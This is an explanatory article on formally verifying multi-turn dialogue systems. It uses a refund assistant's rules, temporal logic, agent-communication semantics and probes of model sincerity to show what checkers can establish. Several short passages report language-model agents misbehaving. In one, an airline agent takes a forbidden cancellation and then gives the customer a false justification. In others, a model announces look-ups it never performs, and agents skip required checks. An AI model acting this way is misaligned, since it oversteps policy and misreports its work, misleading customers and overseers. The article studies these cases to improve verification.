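# Formal verification of multi-turn dialogue systems

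## What it means to prove something about a conversation

Formal verification of a dialogue system uses mathematical methods to show that a conversational agent follows stated rules throughout a conversation, or to find a conversation in which it breaks one. The agent may be a program that negotiates with other programs, a chatbot that books hotel rooms, or a language model that answers customers and can also move money. Judging each reply separately is not enough, because whether a reply is acceptable can depend on what happened earlier in the conversation. For example, an assistant should say "Your refund is on its way" only after it has checked whose account it is paying from.

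Researchers first applied these methods to conversations between software agents. Standard languages such as KQML and FIPA-ACL gave these agents a fixed set of message types. Around 2004, Walton's *Model Checking Agent Dialogues* used SPIN, a tool for checking systems whose parts run at the same time, to check negotiations between such agents. Work on chatbots for people came later. In *RV4Chatbot*, Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando (2024) reported knowing of no studies but their own that checked human-chatbot conversations as they ran, and of one proposal for checking a hotel-booking bot at design time. The newest work concerns language models that call tools. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies from this area, excluding chatbots that only talk, and concluded that no system yet gives formally grounded safety guarantees for a whole task.

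### A refund assistant and its four rules

Take an online shop whose assistant handles refunds. It chats with customers, looks up accounts and orders, pays refunds, and can pass the conversation to an employee. The shop sets it four rules:

1. The assistant pays no refund on an account before it has identified the owner of that account.
2. It pays at most one refund per order.
3. Every refund request ends in a refund, a refusal or a handover to a human.
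4. The user can always reach a human.

Benchmarks for customer-service agents contain very similar rules. The retail policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025) requires the agent to authenticate customers at the start, even those who have already given a user id, and to refuse requests about anyone else's account. Its predecessor, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), lets an agent return or exchange each delivered order only once. The shop's fourth rule is more generous than the one in τ²-Bench, where the agent transfers a customer to a human if and only if it cannot handle the request itself. A customer who would rather talk to a person about an ordinary request gets no transfer.

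Even short rules need to be written carefully. The first rule needs the words "of that account" because proving her identity should not give a customer access to her neighbour's orders. The third rule does not cover a customer who closes the window halfway through.

### The basic terms

A *turn* is one user message and the system's reply, such as "I want my money back for the kettle" followed by "Which email address did you order with?" A *dialogue trace* records the conversation as a sequence of sets of facts, one per turn. The trace of a short refund case might hold three sets, for a request, an identification and a payment.

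The contents of a trace limit what anyone can check afterwards. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a support desk where the agent must confirm that an order is eligible before refunding it, but the payment tool, like a real one, pays out either way. A full-price refund ends in the same reply whether or not the agent made the check. A language model that read only the customer's request and the final reply flagged such faulty runs no more often than the correct runs they were made from. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged. A useful trace of the refund assistant therefore has to include its look-ups and payments as well as its words.

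A *dialogue protocol* is a set of rules that determines which moves each party may make at each point in a conversation. In Walton's bargaining protocol, for instance, a buyer who has received an offer may accept it, reject it or propose another price. *DialFork* (2026) represents protocols in general as a set of states, a set of actions open to the agent, an objective, and a function that maps the current state and the user's input to the next state. If the refund assistant is waiting for identification and the customer supplies matching details, the function returns the state in which the owner counts as identified. A conversation *conforms* when its turns follow the protocol. According to *DialFork*, most conversational systems never declare a protocol, and their procedure stays implicit in the agent's instructions and the underlying business process.

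A *specification* is a requirement written in a formal language, so that a trace or a system either satisfies it or does not. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) uses a language with constructs named Before and After, each of which takes two events. The shop's first rule could become, roughly, a Before with identification and payment as its events. A protocol defines all the permitted moves, whereas a specification is one condition that must hold whatever moves occur. It makes sense to check a protocol against a specification because even a complete and orderly refund procedure can allow two refunds on one order.

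*Model checking* does this by automatically searching every reachable state of a model for a violation of the specification. For the shop's procedure, it would either prove that no path leads to a second refund or return a *counterexample*, a concrete conversation in which a customer gets one.

A *runtime monitor* is a program that reads a conversation as it happens and reports whether the specification still holds. It could raise an alarm when the assistant is about to pay a customer it has not identified. The monitors that Gatti and colleagues describe return true, false or inconclusive. The inconclusive verdict is unavoidable because, three turns into a refund request with no outcome yet, nobody can tell whether rule 3 will hold. A monitor also checks only the conversation it is reading. The software in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) is deliberately limited in this way. It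 checks concrete properties of messages as they pass, without proving anything about the full state space, so that the check is light enough for a live deployment.

A *certificate* is a stated bound on the probability of a violation, together with its assumptions and confidence level. One example is "with 95% confidence, the assistant pays an unidentified customer in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, provided that customers behave like those in the sample."

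### Proof and testing

A test covers the conversations that someone tried. A proof covers every conversation in a stated class, including those that nobody thought of.

In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 20 current language models on 132 customer-service cases, with eleven planned conversations per case and another language model playing the customer. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, completed 94.1% of the conversations as the written policy required. That figure can help a shop choose a model, but it doesn't guarantee that the next conversation will follow the policy, even with the same customer and the same request. Yao and colleagues measured this variation directly by repeating identical tasks, so that only the random choice of words differed between trials. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61% of their retail tasks in a single trial, but only about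 25% in all eight trials. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the gap between passing once and passing every time will remain until the failure rate is very near zero, because the chance of at least one failure grows with each trial.

A test record without errors also proves less than it seems to. One of Mohammadi's automated judges raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate still extended to 3.6%, because a judge with that true rate would get through 100 correct runs without a false alarm about one time in forty. Similarly, if the refund assistant broke no rule in 100 test conversations, the interval for its violation rate would also extend to 3.6%, and that bound would apply only to customers like those in the test.

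If a customer can send six kinds of message at each turn, there are about 60 million different ten-turn conversations. A model checker can check them all without replaying each one, because it explores the states the assistant can be in. Two conversations that leave the assistant in the same state (owner identified, nothing paid yet) have the same possible continuations, so the checker needs to explore those continuations only once.

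To check a negotiation protocol, Walton replaced each decision of the bargaining agents with an arbitrary choice between success and failure, so that the model checker had to follow both. The checker found that if the procedure supplying the seller's opening price failed, the seller stopped with an error and the buyer waited until it timed out. The design had assumed that this procedure would not fail. Across the protocols in the study, model checking exposed problems that simulation had missed. The agents could in principle bargain forever, so Walton cut the negotiation off after 50 cycles to make the search finite, and the proof covers only negotiations up to that length. Walton fixed the pricing problem by declaring that the price procedure cannot fail, so the proof also depends on that assumption, which may well be true of the real procedure.

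### The five parts of a guarantee

A full guarantee for the shop's first rule could be that the program that authorises payments never releases a refund before it has identified the account owner. This would hold with certainty for every user, including one who chooses each message after reading the last reply. It would depend on the assumptions that the identity check never accepts the wrong person, that no other program can release a payment, and that the running code behaves like the model the checker searched.

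Any statement proved about a conversation has five parts: the component it covers, the users it allows for, the property, the strength of the conclusion, and the assumptions. If one is missing, readers tend to fill it in themselves, usually in a way that makes the result seem stronger than it is.

The component here is the payment program. The language model that writes the replies lies outside it, so the guarantee would still hold if the model told customers something false. *The Agent Knew* (2026) describes an airline agent that made a cancellation the policy forbade, since the customer had booked more than 24 hours earlier and met none of the other conditions. The agent then told the customer that the booking qualified because it was less than 24 hours old. A check on the actions alone would have caught the cancellation but missed the false reason, and someone who read only the replies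 would have found the explanation sensible. An agent's words can also fail to match its actions in more ordinary ways. Muse Glimmer 30B, one of the models that Deng and colleagues tested, often said it would look something up and then ended its turn without doing so.

**The users** may be scripted, sending a fixed list of messages; random, drawing messages from some distribution; or adaptive, choosing each message based on the replies so far. A guarantee for one kind of user does not carry over to a more demanding kind. A user's temperament can also matter. In 34 of the cases that Deng and colleagues used, the policy requires a handover after a refusal. Averaged over 14 models, completion of these cases fell from 71.6% with a neutral customer to 47.7% with one who gives up early, because this customer tends to say "never mind" before the agent has taken a callback number. Across all the cases,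 the share of wrong decisions barely changed. A customer who gives up early could also break the shop's third rule, so a guarantee for that rule must either assume that users stay to the end or count their leaving as an ending.

**The property** proved is exactly the one the specification states. The guarantee above covers only the order of identification and payment, so it does not rule out paying twice. Properties of outcomes and properties of procedure are especially easy to confuse. Yao and colleagues score an agent by the final state of the database and the information in its replies. They acknowledge that an agent could pass even if it issued a return without the explicit customer consent their policy requires. Deng and colleagues examined conversations in which the agent reached the right decision through a faulty process. In 67% of these, the agent skipped a required look-up, and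 in another 27% it did the look-up only after the decision. Most of the skipped look-ups would not have changed the answer. Agents seldom omitted the identity check, which is somewhat reassuring for rule 1, but tests cannot guarantee that they never will.

A proof about a conversation can establish its conclusion either with certainty or with a stated probability. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) takes the probabilistic approach. It defines the quantity to bound as the lowest probability of staying safe for *k* turns that any adaptive user, within set limits, can bring about. If a system stays safe in each turn with probability at least *p*, whatever happened in earlier turns, then it stays safe for *k* turns with probability at least *p*ᵏ. With *p* = 0.95, this bound is about 0.60 for ten turns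 and 0.36 for twenty, so a high bound for each turn can still give a weak guarantee for the whole conversation.

The practical value of a guarantee often depends on its assumptions. The formal result of Liu and colleagues covers users who stay within a small number of character edits of a reference message. They acknowledge that it does not cover people who rephrase a request or lead up to it gradually. Every proof in this field also assumes that the formal specification means what its author intended. If it doesn't, even a correct proof establishes the wrong property. Dantas and colleagues cite one benchmark on which language models translated plain-language task descriptions into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 25% to 34% of the time.

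### Three kinds of dialogue system

How much of this can be proved depends on the system. Software agents that exchange *typed messages* are the easiest case, because each message carries its type with it, so a program that receives "reject" has no text to interpret. These systems are still hard to verify because the agents run at the same time. Messages can cross or arrive late in more combinations than a designer can foresee, and the number of states can outgrow the machine's memory. Walton's method keeps the model small by replacing decisions with arbitrary choices, but as a result it can show only that a negotiation ends, not that it ends in a particular way.

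*Chatbots with designed flows* let the customer write anything. A trained classifier assigns each message to one of a list of intents, such as "request refund", and the bot gives a reply its developer prepared. Everything after the classifier is a protocol much like Walton's, so both model checking and monitoring apply to it. Gatti and colleagues tried monitoring on a bot that helps users lay out a factory floor, where a request to put a robot on an occupied spot breaks a rule. They deliberately did not check whether the classifier assigns the right intent. That omission would be serious for the refund assistant, because if the classifier labels "I never asked for a refund" as a refund request, the bot can follow its protocol exactly and still do the wrong thing.

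With *language models*, the replies are free text too. The developer has not written them in advance, and the same message can get different replies on different days. There is often no declared protocol to check against, and sometimes there are no rules at all. *SpecGuard* (2026), which concerns attempts to talk a model out of its safety training over several turns, had to write its specification from scratch because earlier work had categorized such attempts without stating what a conversation may not contain. Rules that are too broad forbid harmless talk about sensitive subjects, while rules that are too narrow miss attempts made up of innocent-looking turns. Some guarantees about open-ended conversation are impossible in principle. A shop can avoid part of the difficulty by letting the language model talk while a small conventional program decides about payments. Rules 1 and 2 then become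 questions about that program, provided it keeps its own record of identifications and refunds instead of relying on what the language model reports.

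## Deciding what a requirement can refer to: beliefs, commitments or visible moves

Suppose the shop also wants a rule that its assistant must not mislead customers about refunds. Someone has to decide what this rule refers to before anyone can check it. It could concern beliefs, so that the assistant never announces a refund when it believes there is none. It could concern promises, so that the shop pays every refund the assistant has promised. Or it could concern the order of events, so that the assistant announces a payment only after the payment program has recorded one. Researchers on software agents developed a vocabulary for each reading, and the choice between them determines what a checker can learn from a transcript.

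### Beliefs and intentions

The agent languages KQML and FIPA-ACL build on the philosopher John Austin's observation that some utterances are actions. For example, a judge marries a couple by declaring them married. Both languages therefore define what an agent does by sending given content as each type of message, such as "inform" or "request".

KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) assumes that every agent keeps a knowledge base of statements it holds true. Chopra and Singh (2011) explain in *Agent Communication* that an agent may send a "tell" message only if the content is in its knowledge base, and the receiver then adds the content to its own. This works if one team builds all the agents and they cooperate, but a refund assistant that believed everything customers told it would issue refunds for items they had not returned.

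The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body, gave its own language a more careful definition. Under the standard that FIPA (2002) published, an agent *i* that informs an agent *j* of a statement φ believes φ, intends *j* to believe it too, and does not think that *j* already has a view on the matter. The formal version has a precondition and an effect:

- Precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
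- Effect: Bⱼφ

Bᵢφ means that *i* believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that *j* either believes φ or believes its negation, and Uifⱼφ means that *j* thinks one of the two is more likely without believing it. The intention comes from a separate axiom, by which an agent that intends to send a message also intends its effect. The effect may not occur, because *j* may not trust *i*.

Under FIPA's standard, when the refund assistant informs a customer that her money is on its way, it must believe this, want her to believe it, and not think she already has an opinion about it. If she has just written "I think you've paid me", the correct message type is "confirm" instead. The customer may conclude that the assistant believes what it told her, but this conclusion depends on the assistant being sincere. The standard excludes agents that have a reason to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information.

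FIPA also acknowledged that it had not solved the problem of showing that a given program meets these definitions. The standard does not require a program to store its goals and intentions explicitly. They may be implicit in "the call stack and programming assumptions of a simple Java or database agent", so someone inspecting the program might find nothing labelled as an intention.

### Wooldridge's objection

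Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, explained why this problem is so hard. The definition of a message type works as a specification of the sender, so ordinary program verification would require proving that the condition for informing holds whenever the program sends "inform φ". In FIPA-ACL, that condition is that the program believes φ. Nobody knew how to work out which states of an arbitrary program count as believing φ, and without that translation there is no definite claim to prove.

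This argument assumes that the examiner has the whole program. Most people who deal with an agent are in a worse position because they see only its messages. Chopra and Singh imagine a merchant who tells a customer that a shipment will arrive on Wednesday, but it does not. The merchant may have believed what it said, had no such belief, or been unsure and wanted the sale. The customer receives the same message in each case and cannot tell the cases apart without auditing the merchant's records. Walton adds that an insincere agent can always simulate whatever internal state the rules demand. Wooldridge's *Semantic Issues in the Verification of Agent Communication Languages* (2000) calls a language's semantics verifiable if an independent observer could determine whether an agent conforms to it. FIPA-ACL does not meet that standard.

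One solution is to consider only programs in which "belief" has an exact meaning, such as those written in the agent programming language AgentSpeak. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) uses AgentSpeak's definition of belief to define messages by what the program does. The method does not cover a business partner's agent written in another language.

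Wooldridge's solution replaces belief with a definition of knowledge from distributed computing theory. A program's local state consists of its position in the code and the values of its variables. The program knows φ if φ is true in every situation in which it could be in that local state. In his example, a short program sets a variable *x* to 5 and commits to not announcing "*x* > 6" until *x* is 7. It then adds 1 to *x* repeatedly until *x* exceeds 6, and makes the announcement. Because *x* is always 7 when the program reaches that line, and the value of *x* is part of its local state, anyone with the code can prove that the program knows what it announces.

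The drawback of this change is that a program can know only what is true. A merchant that expected the shipment on Wednesday, and was wrong, did not know that it would come, so its message broke the rule just as a lie would. Wooldridge's version of "inform" is checkable partly because it no longer distinguishes lies from honest mistakes.

### Commitments

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, moved the meaning of messages out of the agents' minds altogether. In a social commitment, a *debtor* owes something to a *creditor*, and whether the debtor has delivered depends on the facts, not on what either party thinks. Chopra and Singh write a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). If the antecedent holds, the debtor owes the creditor the consequent. When the refund assistant writes "I will refund you if you return the item", it creates this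 commitment on the shop's behalf:

C(shop, customer, item returned, refund paid)

At first the commitment is conditional, and the shop owes nothing while the customer still has the kettle. Once the kettle reaches the warehouse, the antecedent holds and the shop owes the refund unconditionally. Paying the refund discharges the commitment, even if the shop pays before the kettle comes back, because the consequent then holds.

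If the kettle has arrived and the shop never pays, the shop has violated the commitment. An observer will have trouble confirming "never", because a shop that has not paid after three weeks might still pay in the fourth. A promise with a deadline is much easier to check. If the assistant had promised the money within 14 days of the return, an observer could tell from the records on day 15 whether the shop had broken its word.

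The effect of a cancellation depends on when it happens, so the life-cycle diagram in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* has two arrows for it. A shop that withdraws its offer while the customer still has the kettle ends the commitment, but withdrawing after she has returned it is a violation. Without this distinction, a debtor could escape any debt by cancelling at the last moment. Singh also lets the group in which the parties deal, such as an online marketplace, set its own limits on cancellation. The customer can release the shop by saying she has decided to keep the kettle, and this release counts as neither success nor failure.

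Walton's 2004 paper swaps Singh's two roles: the creditor commits to an action, and the debtor is the one for whom it is done. Singh's usage matches ordinary debts, in which the debtor is the one who owes the money.

Commitments can also cover plain statements. According to Singh, an assertion commits the speaker to what it states, so if the assistant writes "Your refund has gone out" when it hasn't, the shop is at fault whatever the assistant believed. Fornara, Vigano and Colombetti (2004) defined a library of messages by their effects on commitments, with a syntax compatible with FIPA's. A designer can therefore keep message types like FIPA's without defining them in terms of beliefs.

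Commitments also make requirements more flexible. Chopra and Singh describe a purchase protocol in which a customer has to accept an offer before paying. A customer who pays straight away breaks the protocol, although the merchant has no reason to complain. If the rules mention only commitments, she has done nothing wrong. Commitments also reveal changes that a list of permitted messages can hide. In another of their examples, the seller may send an updated offer after the buyer has accepted the first. This sequence of messages is legal, but if the new price is higher, the seller has cancelled one commitment and replaced it with another.

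A checker that works with commitments needs reliable facts about the world, and the transcript may not contain them. In Chopra and Singh's sample protocol, a message reporting a payment or delivery makes it count as having happened. If the refund shop adopted that convention, a customer could make it owe a refund by typing "I posted it yesterday". The shop should instead take "item returned" from a warehouse scan. It also has to decide which sentences create commitments, since some customers would read "I'll see what I can do about a refund" as a promise and others as a polite evasion.

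### Dialogue games

A requirement can also refer just to the moves the parties make, without mentioning their beliefs or commitments. This approach comes from the philosophical study of argument. Douglas Walton (not the Walton who model-checked negotiations) and Erik Krabbe classified human dialogues by purpose, into types such as persuasion, negotiation and inquiry. Peter McBurney, Simon Parsons and others developed dialogue games for software agents. The rules of such a game determine how a dialogue opens, which moves are legal at each point, what each move adds to or removes from a public record, and how the dialogue closes.

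The public record consists of *commitment stores*, one for each party. A party's store contains the statements it has asserted or conceded and not withdrawn. If someone challenges one of these statements, the party must defend or withdraw it. These commitments differ from Singh's because they do not oblige anyone to pay or deliver anything.

A persuasion dialogue opens with an assertion and closes when the person who made it withdraws it or the other side concedes. For example, a customer claims that her kettle arrived cracked, and the claim enters her store. When the assistant challenges it, she has to give a reason or withdraw. She replies that the courier's photo shows the crack, which adds a second statement to her store. The assistant then concedes, which adds her original claim to its own store and closes the dialogue. If the assistant later refuses the refund because the customer broke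 the kettle herself, a checker can find the contradiction from the assistant's store, without having to establish whether the assistant was really persuaded.

Medellin, Atkinson and McBurney (2009), in *Model Checking Command Dialogues*, studied a game in which one agent issues a command and the other may accept it, refuse it, ask about it or challenge it. The receiver can accept in only three of the model's nine states: the one just after the command and the two in which the commander has supplied evidence. An observer can therefore tell from the sequence of moves whether an acceptance was legal. The model omits the agents' mental states and the contents of their messages. Model checking showed that even this simple game has a flaw in its closing rules, which allow the two agents to argue forever. A refund dispute could do the same if the assistant were free to challenge every reason the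 customer gave.

Leaving out the contents also lets a player lie without breaking a rule. The rules allow a customer to send a doctored photo and an assistant to reject a genuine one.

### What a transcript can settle

The table compares the three vocabularies by applying each to the same message, "Your refund has gone out", which the assistant sends although the shop has paid nothing.

| The rule refers to | The message breaks the rule if | Evidence needed | What the rule misses |
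|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | the assistant did not believe it | the assistant's beliefs, which no transcript contains | false statements that the assistant believed |
| Commitments | no refund had gone out | the message and the payment records | whether the falsehood was deliberate |
| Moves | the protocol allows it only after a recorded payment | a trace that includes payments | falsehoods in any move that the protocol allows |

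Chopra and Singh prefer commitments for business use. They think that compliance with belief-based rules is impossible to verify, and that a fixed order of messages is easy to check but forbids too many sensible conversations. Their argument is convincing for a customer who pays early, but it doesn't apply to every rule. Paying a refund before identifying the customer is unsafe, even if the right person gets the money. Rules 1 and 2 of the refund shop should therefore refer to moves and their order. Rule 4 should too, because it requires one move, asking for a human, to be available at every point. Rule 3 is closer to a commitment, because the shop owes each customer who asks for a refund some outcome. None of the four rules needs to mention beliefs, but a rule against lying would.

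### Can anyone verify a language model's sincerity?

Language models give some reason to reopen the question, because their developers can inspect them far more closely than a customer can inspect a merchant. Whoever runs a model can read its weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing each word).

This access would have to settle, for example, why the airline agent in *The Agent Knew* falsely told a customer that a booking was less than 24 hours old. The agent may have represented the booking's age correctly and stated something else, it may have got the age wrong, or it may have produced a plausible reason without having anything that deserves to be called a belief about the date. These possibilities are much the same as those for the merchant's shipment, and the false sentence alone is not enough to tell which one occurred.

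Activations might provide evidence of whether an agent is sincere. Researchers train *probes*, small classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether, for example, a statement is true. If a reliable probe had marked the 24-hour claim as false while the agent was writing it, the airline would have had evidence of insincerity that nobody could have obtained from the merchant's messages. A developer can also alter the activations that the probe uses and see whether the reply changes, which helps show whether those activations influence what the model writes or merely accompany it. Access to activations also weakens Walton's point about simulated sincerity, since a model would have to produce misleading activations as well as misleading words.

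It does not remove Wooldridge's objection, however, because the objection already assumed access to the complete program. He lacked a translation from the program's states to its beliefs, and the weights do not include one. A probe is a proposed translation, and researchers have to test it on cases where they know the model's belief by other means. They can easily label a statement as true or false, or instruct a model to lie, but neither establishes what the model believes. A probe that performs well on such examples may have picked up the truth of a statement, how often people repeat it, or the role the model is playing. These usually coincide for simple facts but may differ in the disputed cases where an airline would want to use the probe.

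FIPA's definition of "inform" also requires more than a belief: the agent must have an intention and a view of what the listener already thinks. Its logic assumes that an agent's beliefs never contradict one another and that the agent is always right about its own attitudes. A language model that affirms a statement in one phrasing and denies it in another does not fit that logic, however good the probe. Access to activations makes it possible to test sincerity experimentally, and a well-tested probe could support a claim with a stated error rate, but this would not prove that the model conforms to FIPA's definition. Customers could not check the claim themselves, because they see only the replies.

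Wooldridge's concept of knowledge is easier to apply. A model's weights stay the same while it answers a customer, so its information about her case is in the text it has received. If that text includes a correct look-up result with the booking date, the model knows the date in Wooldridge's sense, even if its activations make no use of it. An airline could therefore require that the agent never contradict a look-up result it has received, and check this from a trace that includes the look-ups. The rule would catch the false 24-hour claim whenever the agent had looked up the booking first, and nobody would have to decide whether the agent had lied. A trace is also enough to detect broken promises, such as Muse Glimmer 30B's unkept offers to look something up.

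## Writing dialogue requirements in temporal logic

A designer can use *temporal logic* to state rules about moves and their order. Temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. The designer first lists the *atomic propositions*, basic statements that are true or false at a given turn. The refund assistant needs propositions for a refund request, a successful identity check, a payment, a refusal and a handover. The set of facts for each turn of a dialogue trace contains the propositions true at that turn.

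### Linear temporal logic on finite traces

In 1977, Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) for reasoning about programs. Its formulas describe infinite traces, which suit systems meant to run forever, such as operating systems and traffic lights, but a conversation with a shop usually ends within minutes. De Giacomo and Vardi examined a version for finite traces, LTLf, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013). LTLf has the same syntax as LTL but is easier to check. As *NeuroSTAR* (2026) explains, an LTLf formula compiles into a deterministic finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a trace one step at a time, whereas LTL needs automata that work on infinite input.

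The standard grammar, as in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026), allows five forms of formula, where p is an atomic proposition:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

In a trace of n turns, these have the following meanings at turn i:

- p holds if the set of facts for turn i contains p.
- ¬φ ("not") holds if φ does not, and φ ∧ ψ ("and") holds if both parts do.
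- X φ ("next") holds if there is a turn i + 1 and φ holds there.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds at some turn k, from i to n, and φ holds at every turn from i to k − 1.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at turn 1. The other operators are abbreviations. F φ ("eventually") means that φ holds now or at some later turn, and G φ ("always") means that φ holds now and at every later turn. Weak next, N φ, is like X φ except that it also holds at the last turn. Weak until, φ W ψ, is like φ U ψ except that it also holds if ψ never does and φ holds from now through the last turn. "Or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) have their usual meanings.

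Some formulas change their meaning when the trace is finite. On infinite traces, G F offer means that the assistant offers help infinitely often. On a finite trace it means only that the assistant offers help in the last turn, because "eventually" at the last turn can only refer to that turn. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) repeats De Giacomo and Vardi's warning that directly nested temporal operators give uninteresting formulas in LTLf. LTLf also cannot express some requirements, since it is weaker than regular expressions, according to *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020). For example, it cannot require a reminder on turns 1, 3, 5 and so on while leaving the other turns free, though few shops would need this.

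Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a kettle, proves her identity and gets the money. She then asks for a refund on a toaster and leaves one turn later without an answer. The table evaluates G(request → F refund), which requires a refund after every request. The table is easiest to fill in from the bottom, because "eventually" and "always" depend on later turns.

| Turn | Facts | F refund | request → F refund | G(request → F refund) |
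|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | request | true | true | false |
| 2 | identified | true | true | false |
| 3 | refund | true | true | false |
| 4 | request | false | false | false |
| 5 | none | false | true | true |

The formula is false at turn 1 because the toaster request goes unanswered, so the trace does not satisfy it. If the assistant refunded the toaster in a sixth turn, every entry in the table would become true.

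### Formulas for order, repetition and outcome

Rule 1 forbids a refund on an account before the assistant has identified its owner:

¬refund(a) W identified(a), for each account a

LTLf has no variables, so this line stands for one formula per account. Each formula needs the weak until because the ordinary "until" requires its second condition to occur eventually. Teaching slides in *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) give a similar rule, "not(cookie) until homework-done". Under the ordinary "until", a child who does no homework and gets no cookie breaks this rule. In the shop's case, the assistant would have to identify every account holder in every conversation.

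Propositions must be defined as carefully as operators are chosen. A single turn can contain both an identity check and a payment, and the set of facts for that turn does not record their order. The shop should therefore count identified(a) as true in a turn only if the check succeeded before any payment in that turn.

Rule 2 allows at most one refund per order:

G(refund(o) → N G ¬refund(o)), for each order o

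Once the assistant refunds an order, it must not refund that order in any later turn. With X in place of N, a valid refund in the last turn would break the rule, because there is no next turn. The formula does not catch two payments in the same turn, because the set of propositions for a turn contains refund(o) only once, however often the assistant pays. The shop could add a proposition for a double payment and require that it never hold. A trace also covers only one conversation. If the assistant refunds an order on Monday and again in a new conversation on Tuesday, both traces satisfy the formula. To catch this, the shop needs either a trace that follows the order across conversations or a fact at the start of each conversation showing earlier refunds.

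Rule 3 requires an outcome for every request:

G(request(o) → F(refund(o) ∨ refusal(o) ∨ handover)), for each order o

The order label matters here too, because without it a refund for the kettle would also settle an earlier request about the toaster. The shop's list of outcomes may also be too short. *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark of return requests under ambiguous retail policies, uses seven categories of outcome, including replacement. Rule 3 as written does not count replacements, so an assistant that sent a new kettle would break the rule unless the shop added them to the formula.

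### Reaching a human

Rule 4 gives every user a way to reach a human at any time. The obvious formula, G(asks → F handover), is too weak to express this. It requires only that each request eventually lead to a handover, so it would still hold if the shop removed the button users press to ask.

No other LTLf formula over these facts would work either. A system satisfies an LTLf formula if all its traces do. Suppose an assistant has a "talk to a person" button and a copy of it doesn't. Every conversation with the copy could also occur with the original if the customer didn't press the button. Any formula that holds for all the original's conversations therefore holds for all the copy's too, although only the original obeys rule 4. The shop could get around this by recording at each turn whether the button is visible, but a visible button may not work.

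*Computation tree logic* (CTL) describes all the ways in which a conversation could continue from a given state. It puts A ("on every path") or E ("on some path") in front of each temporal operator. Rule 4 could become:

AG EF handover

This requirement says that from every state a conversation can reach, some continuation leads to a handover. The copy without a button fails it. An assistant that answers each request for a human with either a handover or "Can I help you instead?" passes because a handover is always possible, even though the assistant could keep asking the question forever and the customer could not force a handover.

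*Alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL) makes it possible to name who must be able to bring about a result:

AG ⟨⟨user⟩⟩F handover

A requirement can state that, at every point, the user has a strategy that leads to a handover whatever the other parties do. Jha, Belardinelli and Toni (2019), in *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory*, used a more general strategy logic to express whether a debater can be sure of winning. They explain that E in CTL corresponds to a coalition of all the parties. EF handover therefore means only that the user and the assistant could reach a human if they cooperated.

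The ATL formula still leaves some decisions to the shop. It holds even if the only way to reach a human is to type an unadvertised phrase, because it requires only that a strategy exists, even one no customer would think of. "Whatever the other parties do" also includes employees not picking up. To allow for this, the shop could define a handover as joining the queue, or add the staff to the coalition.

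The intended rule may also be unclear. The τ²-Bench retail policy restricts transfers to requests the agent cannot handle. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) summarises the benchmark's description of the transfer tool, which also lists a customer's explicit request for a human as a reason to transfer. These two texts lead to different formulas, and logic cannot determine which one the shop should choose.

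### A rule with a probability

*Probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL) replaces "on every path" and "on some path" with a bound on probability. Suppose the shop wants customers to have at least a 95% chance of an outcome within four turns of a request:

P≥1[G(request → P≥0.95[F≤4 outcome])]

The inner part of the formula sets the 95% bound and the four-turn limit. The outer part requires, with probability 1, that the bound hold whenever a customer makes a request. The formula is therefore stricter than a 95% average. Suppose nine requests in ten are simple and meet the limit with probability 0.99, while the rest are disputed and meet it with probability 0.6. The average is 95.1%, but the assistant still violates the formula because disputed requests fall below the bound. Checking the formula requires probabilities for both the customers' and the assistant's behavior, and obtaining these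 for a language model is a separate problem.

### Safety, liveness and common patterns

A *safety property* requires that something bad never happen, and a finite conversation is enough to show a violation. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happen, so a violation can't be shown while the conversation is unfinished. Rules 1 and 2 are safety properties, and Rule 3 is a liveness property. Rule 4 and the PCTL rule are neither, because they concern the possible continuations of a conversation and can't be checked from a single trace. Checking them requires a model of the system.

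A runtime monitor can report a breach of rule 1 in the turn where it happens, and a program can prevent the breach by blocking one payment. Blocking moves does not help with rule 3, since the assistant breaks it by failing to do something. An advantage of LTLf is that a monitor can give a final verdict on rule 3 once the conversation has ended. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* notes that a formula with only infinite counterexamples in LTL can have finite ones in LTLf. As with commitments, a deadline helps, because rule 3 would be a safety property if it required an outcome within ten turns.

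Many dialogue requirements follow one of five patterns:

| Pattern | Formula | Example | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | G ¬p | The assistant never reveals a full card number. | safety |
| Precedence | ¬p W q | It pays no refund before an identity check. | safety |
| Response | G(p → F q) | Every request leads to an outcome. | liveness |
| Bounded repair | G(p → N(q ∨ N q)) | It corrects a misunderstanding within two turns. | safety |
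| Termination | F end | The conversation closes properly. | liveness |

Rule 2 is an absence requirement that begins after the first refund. The constructs Before and After in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* correspond to precedence and response. Every LTLf trace ends by definition, so checking termination, such as whether a protocol lets two parties argue forever, requires LTL and infinite traces.

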